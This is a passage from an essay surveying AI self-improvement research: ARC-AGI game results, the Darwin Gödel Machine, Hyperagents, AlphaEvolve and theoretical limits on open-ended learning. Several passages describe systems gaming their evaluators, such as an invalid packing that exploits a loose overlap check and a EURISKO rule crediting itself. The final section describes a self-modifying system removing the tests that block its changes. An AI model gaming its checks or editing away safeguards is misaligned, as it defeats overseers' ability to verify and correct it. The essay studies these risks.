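The games seem to have required more than recalling stored answers. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. When the testers let it write code in a separate trial, it built small tools for the game it was playing. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict where patrols would move and compare those predictions with what happened. By contrast, AM and EURISKO mostly depended on Lenat for a better way of representing their subject.

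Still, the makers of these models may have trained them on games of this type. The foundation warns that a company could generate similar games in bulk, and the public examples had been available for four months when Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributes that result to stronger logical reasoning. That may be right, but practice on similar games could also have contributed, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The secret games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice wouldn't teach a model their rules. It might teach good habits for exploring small grid worlds, which is a narrower ability than handling any kind of new situation.

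The scores of some weaker models are a reason for caution. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 96.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, but scored only 2.55% on the games. Meta's Muse Spark Open got 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42% on the games. All three tests use coloured grids and draw on the same basic ideas, so a person who did very well on one would be unlikely to do so badly on another. We can't tell from the scores whether the models' skill at the puzzles came from practice on similar puzzles, or whether the games need an extra ability that appears only in the strongest systems, such as keeping track of a long series of experiments.

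### What the two harnesses measure

A harness is the software that passes each picture from the game to the model and each move back to the game. It also determines what the model can remember. OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and a few brief notes. With a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

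According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its setup by saying that a standard arrangement without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. In September it published results for Astra under both kinds of setup. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
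|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its usual memory, Astra scored almost perfectly however much it reasoned before each move. Without that memory, more reasoning generally helped but never raised its score to the same level. The 37-point difference between the headline scores therefore mostly measures how well the model performs when it has to keep everything it needs in its own notes.

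Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher view that the record depends on heavily optimised prompts and on software that rival developers can't use. The complaint about rivals is fair if the aim is to rank companies, but ARC Prize describes the adapter as containing no hints about the games, only a way of retaining earlier thoughts. Before the launch, the foundation had seen the effect of hints in a harness from researchers at Duke University, who had built in strategies based on a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the part of the solution that people had supplied didn't transfer.

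The higher score is more relevant to what people can program, because the argument is about machines and memory is an ordinary part of a machine. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly at these games. The lower score shows that a general ability can depend on a small piece of ordinary code outside the model.

Even a perfect score covers only a small part of the range that steps 1 and 2 require. ARC Prize says that the test has a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and definite goals, and that it doesn't claim Astra is an AGI. The designers gave every game a winning state, and no game requires a player to use something in a way that the designers hadn't foreseen, which Roli and colleagues say machines can't do.

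### Finding out afterwards

OpenAI writes that it was "puzzled" by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. By the company's account, the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Although OpenAI had built the model, it couldn't tell from the design whether the model was bad at puzzle games or the test was flawed. It found out by reading transcripts and rerunning the games under different conditions.

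Researchers normally learn what a foundation model can do by testing it after training. Most of the GPT-3 paper reports such tests, including some the model failed. To find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol could play *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, the business professor Ethan Mollick had it try. It completed a randomised challenge. One success in a sequel to a well-known game is slight evidence of general learning, but nobody could have learned from the training code whether the model would succeed.

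European lawmakers have had to adapt to this. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. That purpose largely determines whether the Act treats a system as high-risk. The definition suits a program that sorts job applications, because its makers decided what it was for before they built it.

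Regulating AI by its intended use doesn't suit a model that can sort job applications, write poetry and explain tax law. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate category for such models. The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its provider markets it. If training used more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, and the provider has to evaluate it. The number of calculations is a crude substitute for a description of what the model can do, but a company can estimate it before training ends.

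### What is left of step 3

Step 3 is false as a description of what programmers do. GPT-3's developers specified a network, a loss and a way of reducing it, and they chose a body of text. They didn't specify how to add three-digit numbers, or each task that users would later explain in the input. Recent training environments bring back some of the old work, since engineers again decide subject by subject what the model will practise. But a checker that runs a program against its tests only defines what counts as success, and doesn't contain the program itself.

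A defender of the argument could reply that this is training, and that "programming" should mean specifying behaviour. Step 3 is then true by definition, but the argument rules out only writing an enormous rulebook, not building a system that learns.

Foundation models don't show that a learner can have unlimited scope. Jiang and colleagues suggest calling one model more general than another, for a given set of tasks, if it reaches an acceptable standard on more of them and does at least as well on those where the other already reached it. The best models of 2026 are clearly more general than GPT-3 on most sets of tasks that people care about. But each new model could be more general than the last for decades without anyone learning whether their scope has a limit.

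Step 3 still holds if programming means guaranteeing the result. OpenAI chose the data, the answer checkers and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still had to test the model on the games to find out whether it could play them.

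## Do current systems go on learning and improving themselves without limit?

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are about a system that never stops improving. According to step 1, it must be able to learn whatever its next improvement needs, and according to step 2, nobody can limit those needs in advance. Most foundation models don't fit this description, because their weights stop changing when training ends. The company then tests and releases the model, and leaves the weights unchanged until the next version.

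There are practical reasons not to update a model's weights after every conversation. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so training a network on new examples can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one of the main problems in continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning from a stream of new experience. Constant updates would also require storing a separate copy of a huge model for each customer or mixing all customers' data together. Safety tests would be less useful too, because the model could be different a week later.

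Developers instead put new information where the model can read it. Within a conversation, the model can use in-context learning. Between conversations, another program can save notes and copy the relevant ones into the model's input. For example, a one-line note is enough to tell the model that a customer writes dates with the day first. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a system, RSIAgent, that builds up such a memory without changing its weights.

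Notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of practice. A mechanic who has listened to thousands of engines can hear that one is about to fail, but would struggle to write down how. Still, frozen weights aren't a limit in principle. Turing's universal machine has a fixed rule table too, yet it can carry out new tasks because of what is on its tape. A model that can write, run and save programs has something similar to a tape. In practice, it is limited by the quality of its notes and programs, and by whether it can find the right ones among thousands.

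In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that the world is far too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. People become useful in a job partly by learning about particular colleagues and clients, and no training set could cover all that. He wants systems to learn while they are in use instead of relying on knowledge that designers built in.

Sutton accepts something very close to step 2. Roli and colleagues conclude from the impossibility of a complete list that no program can succeed, while Sutton takes it as a reason to write a program that doesn't need the list. He makes a good case for learning during use, but his argument doesn't settle whether that learning has to change the weights.

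### An agent that edits its own code

Some researchers freeze the model and let it rewrite the software around it. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model together with a program that lets it work on software. This first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following loop:

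1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. Give the parent the records of its own attempts at the test tasks, and have it propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more.
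5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the whole Polyglot collection, it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The scores on the whole collection are a fairer measure, because when researchers keep the best of 80 agents, part of its lead on the tasks they used to choose it may be luck.

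The improvements were useful but ordinary. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a single piece of text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These changes helped other models too. The loop had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best agent scored 59.5%.

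Two comparisons suggest why the loop worked. In one, the first agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, so a bad edit made later progress harder. With the archive, the system could recover from bad edits and also build on them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. The archive automated some of the work that Lenat had done by hand with EURISKO.

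The language model, the test tasks and the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say the system is therefore limited by what the model can do. They had hoped to let the agents rewrite the program that trains the model, but this would have taken far more computation. Even without it, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and they don't know whether a longer run would have improved the agents further.

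### Changing how the changes are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine had another fixed part, a human-written procedure that turned an agent's test records into instructions for the next change. This procedure relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the test tasks also gets better at modifying itself. That is reasonable for programming tasks, but an agent that improves at writing poetry doesn't necessarily improve at rewriting its own code.

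Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself.

The researchers tried this in several fields. In one, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The best agents typically got 71% of new papers right, compared with 63% for a system that people had designed and 50% for a coin toss. In another, the agents wrote reward functions, which are formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot by trial and error. They practised writing rewards for walking forward, and the researchers then tested them on writing rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Their rewards usually led the robot to jump, while a version of the older system that the researchers had adapted by hand often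 produced a robot that only stood tall.

Some hyperagents also added tools to track their own progress. One recorded in its notes that version 55 had predicted most accurately which papers would be accepted but had rejected too many, and that version 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine the two.

The best evidence that hyperagents learned how to improve comes from a transfer experiment. The researchers moved meta agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots to a new task, grading answers to difficult mathematics problems. The researchers kept the meta agent fixed and allowed 50 rounds of changes to the task agent.

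| What came from the earlier runs | Typical gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.00 |
| task agent only | 0.10 |
| meta agent only | 0.62 |
| both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so what it had learned about making improvements was apparently useful in other fields too.

The size of the gain is misleading, though. The first task agent scored zero on grading because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from fixing the format. With 200 rounds and a meta agent that could keep changing, systems that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those with a transferred start reached 0.64, a difference that could be due to chance. When the starting point was a good human-built grader, its accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The earlier learning seems to have given the system a faster start, but there is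 little sign that it raised the final level.

A system can keep improving forever without ever passing a certain level. Suppose the first round of changes makes a program 20% faster, and each later round gives half the percentage gain of the one before. The program keeps getting faster but never becomes more than about 46% faster than it was at the start. If every round gave 20%, its speed would double about every four rounds. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure gains over many more rounds than anyone has yet reported for these systems. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

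The agent with the highest score also may not produce the best descendants, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore judges agents partly on how their descendants perform (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

### What AlphaEvolve needs from its users

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) improves programs that people give it rather than rewriting itself. A user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a test, score or judge that determines whether a change is an improvement. Google's Gemini models write modified versions of the program, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the better ones become the starting points for the next round.

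Unlike Levin search, which tries programs in order of length, a language model can use what it has learned from human code to guess which changes are worth trying.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it write programs that search for an answer rather than programs that state one directly. Each program might have 100 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. Calling a language model is slow and takes a lot of computation, but a single call can produce a search program that tries millions of possibilities with little computation.

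Google DeepMind reports that on an earlier set of more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before, which dates from 1969.

The evaluator and the problem stay fixed during a run, so AlphaEvolve can only get better at what the evaluator measures. Suppose someone wants to pack as many circles as possible into a square, and the evaluator checks for overlaps only to three decimal places. A program can then raise its score with an invalid packing in which circles overlap by 0.0004.

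*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) shows how to guard against this. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. It is 3 for the method taught at school, and researchers try to prove that lower values are possible. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that takes about five hours to run and outputs such a value. The researchers then recalculated the result separately with exact fractions, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers.

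Writing an evaluator can take hours or months. Georgiev and colleagues typically needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of specialists using AlphaEvolve, found that they put considerable effort over many months into discovering constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked AlphaEvolve for only after seeing its output.

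This restores a little of step 3. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply tables with 48 multiplications without being told how, but someone had to specify what would count as success. Some problems are hard to score. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises gradually as an answer improves, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. Roli and colleagues' robot has the same difficulty with its coconut.

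### Evaluators that change too

A fixed test eventually stops being useful. Once an agent solves every task, the score can't rise further, and long before that the agent may have learned the peculiarities of the test. Several groups have therefore tried to improve the evaluator along with the agent.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) developed two kinds of program together: some write scientific papers and others review them. A panel of AI judges accepted papers from the resulting writing programs about 1.8 times as often as papers from a comparison system. This is encouraging, but the writing programs may partly have learned what AI judges tend to favor. The researchers also used evolving reviewers to grade computer code, which improved the search for better coding agents.

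*VeriEvolve* (2026) explains that each evaluator in this system stays fixed for a period, and a new one replaces it only after a comparison on examples with known answers that the system hasn't trained on. *VeriEvolve* finds the same dependence on outside checks in its own work and in other recent work. People may let a program improve its evaluator, but they still check the new one against an outside benchmark, a proof checker, known answers or human judgment.

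*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Escher-Loop in which agents improve both themselves and other agents, and the benchmark changes as the agents improve.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools and way of working | language model, tasks, scoring, choice of parents |
| AlphaEvolve | the program that solves the user's problem | problem and evaluator |
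| Hyperagents | the agent and its method of changing itself | language model, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | the agents and their evaluators | the known answers used to approve a new evaluator |

If a system could choose any test, the easiest way to raise its score would be to choose an easier one. EURISKO did something similar when one of its rules recorded itself as the source of other rules' discoveries. The system therefore needs an outside check, but the check doesn't have to limit its scope much. An experiment can act as a check without anyone writing down the right answer first. For example, engineers can test whether a bridge design holds its load by building a model and loading it. Such experiments are slower and more expensive than running a program, so they would limit the pace of improvement more than its range.

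### AI systems that help to build AI

The language model stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine and in the hyperagent experiments. To change it, somebody has to train a new one, and Google already uses AlphaEvolve to help train new models.

Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in a small way the system helped build its own successor. But ten successive gains of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%, and faster training doesn't by itself produce a better model.

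A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company now regularly used the system to design its AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in quickly accessible memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are all the company's own claims.

Whether any of this counts as self-improvement depends on whether the system is the model or the company that builds it. The company, with its researchers, models, chips and data, keeps producing better models, and nobody knows where that process would end. Hall made a similar point about science, which can go on learning after individual scientists have reached their limits. But a released model doesn't train its successor alone. People still set the goals, judge the results and decide what to try next, so the company's progress doesn't show that a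 program can improve without limit.

### Endless improvement at one kind of task

These systems support a weak version of step 1. The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve only because it could learn what each change required, which for 80 rounds was ordinary programming. So a system with limited scope can improve itself. A mathematical result from June 2026 shows that even improvement without end doesn't always require unlimited scope.

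Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, study bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. They object that Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires new and learnable results but doesn't require an agent to get better at anything. They propose instead to measure how much useful information an agent needs.

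Their measure, the bit-equivalent of a level of reward, is the smallest amount of information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action that earns that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

A choice among ten slot machines doesn't meet this definition. An agent may need many tries to find the best machine, but identifying it takes only 3.3 bits, so there is soon nothing useful left to learn. An infinite row of unrelated machines doesn't meet it either, because the bit-equivalent grows at most as the logarithm of the number of rounds, reaching at most about 20 bits after a million rounds.

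Zhu and Van Roy then describe an environment that does qualify, the insatiable linear bandit. In it, an agent faces an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches have a positive value. In every round, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus random noise.

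An agent that knows nothing should leave every switch off, since turning one on lowers its score by a point on average. An agent that knows a switch's value can turn it on if the value is positive and leave it off otherwise, which gains about 0.083 points per switch on average. It therefore has to learn the values of about 12 more switches for each extra point, and there are always more switches to learn.

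Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, fails here. It makes a plausible guess at every hidden value and then acts as if the guesses were right. With infinitely many untested switches, infinitely many look worth turning on. Limiting the agent to the first 100 switches doesn't work either, because the agent then never needs more than 100 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed if it starts with a few switches and considers more over time. They also prove that no agent can make the bit-equivalent grow faster than linearly with time.

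The successful agent is a short program, and its designers can describe in one sentence everything it will ever have to learn. Its next improvement always requires more information, but always the same kind, so endless improvement doesn't by itself require an unlimited range of tasks. Step 2 therefore doesn't follow from step 1. The environment can be open-ended even when reward has a maximum. In another version, the reward is always 0 or 1, so the agent can never succeed more than 100% of the time, but getting closer to 100% takes more and more information.

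The result doesn't apply directly to a machine that redesigns itself, because this agent's program never changes and such a machine might need very different knowledge from one improvement to the next. The agent would also need memory that grows without limit, which no real computer has. Zhu and Van Roy add that their definition covers only bandits, and that people have to plan how quickly the agent takes on more switches. A poor plan might make the agent fail in practice.

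### When changing oneself removes a guarantee

Self-modification can also make learning less reliable. A system may accept a change because it raises the system's score on the available data, even though the change makes that score a worse guide to new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

They illustrate this with a learner that sorts numbers into two classes. It uses a polynomial, a formula such as 2x² − 3x + 1, and puts a number in one class if the result is positive and in the other if it is negative. The learner may raise the polynomial's degree, the highest power of x, whenever this helps it fit its examples. But a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten different numbers, including a random one, so fitting ten examples perfectly with degree 9 is no evidence that the learner will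 classify an eleventh number correctly.

The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of examples for which the rules can produce every possible labelling. For polynomials up to degree 9 on a line, it is 10. If the VC dimension is finite, then for any chosen accuracy and confidence, a fixed number of examples is enough to find nearly the best rule in the set, wherever the examples come from. If it is infinite, no fixed number is enough for every source of examples.

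Wang and colleagues apply this standard theorem to all the rules that a system could reach by modifying itself. They prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if those rules together have a finite VC dimension. A system that can raise the degree of its polynomial without limit loses the guarantee, even if every change improved its score.

This is correct, but a system can still learn without the guarantee, which has to hold for every possible source of data, including very unfavourable ones. Large neural networks can often memorise random labels, yet they predict well on ordinary data because they are more likely to learn some rules than others. A weaker guarantee allows the number of examples to depend on how complicated the right rule is, and a learner that penalises high degrees can have this guarantee with no limit on the degree. The proof that self-modification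 leads to unlimited growth also assumes that the system's score rewards extra capacity for its own sake, which a sensible designer would avoid.

The theorem therefore implies that no one can say beforehand how many examples will be enough for an unbounded learner, one that can eventually represent every pattern. It doesn't rule out writing such a learner, but this is another case where no one can guarantee what the program will do.

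Wang and colleagues suggest a way to keep the stronger guarantee, which they call Two-Gate. A system accepts a change only if it passes two tests:

- The change must improve results on separate data by more than the possible measurement error plus a fixed margin.
- The new rules must belong to a set that the designers fixed beforehand and whose VC dimension is finite.

With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least the margin, which limits the number of changes. For example, a system that starts with an error rate of 30% can accept at most 20 changes if the best rule in the permitted set has an error rate of 10% and the margin is one percentage point. To improve further, it would need a larger set of rules and more data to justify it.

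The guarantee also depends on the two tests staying in place, because a system that could edit them might remove whatever was blocking its next change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends this worry to safety, arguing that unlimited self-modification could leave a system unable to learn general lessons from a limited number of human corrections. Wang and colleagues consider requiring every change to the tests to pass a further test, but that test would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. Designers can avoid it by putting the tests where the system can't edit them, but then the system can't improve that part of itself.
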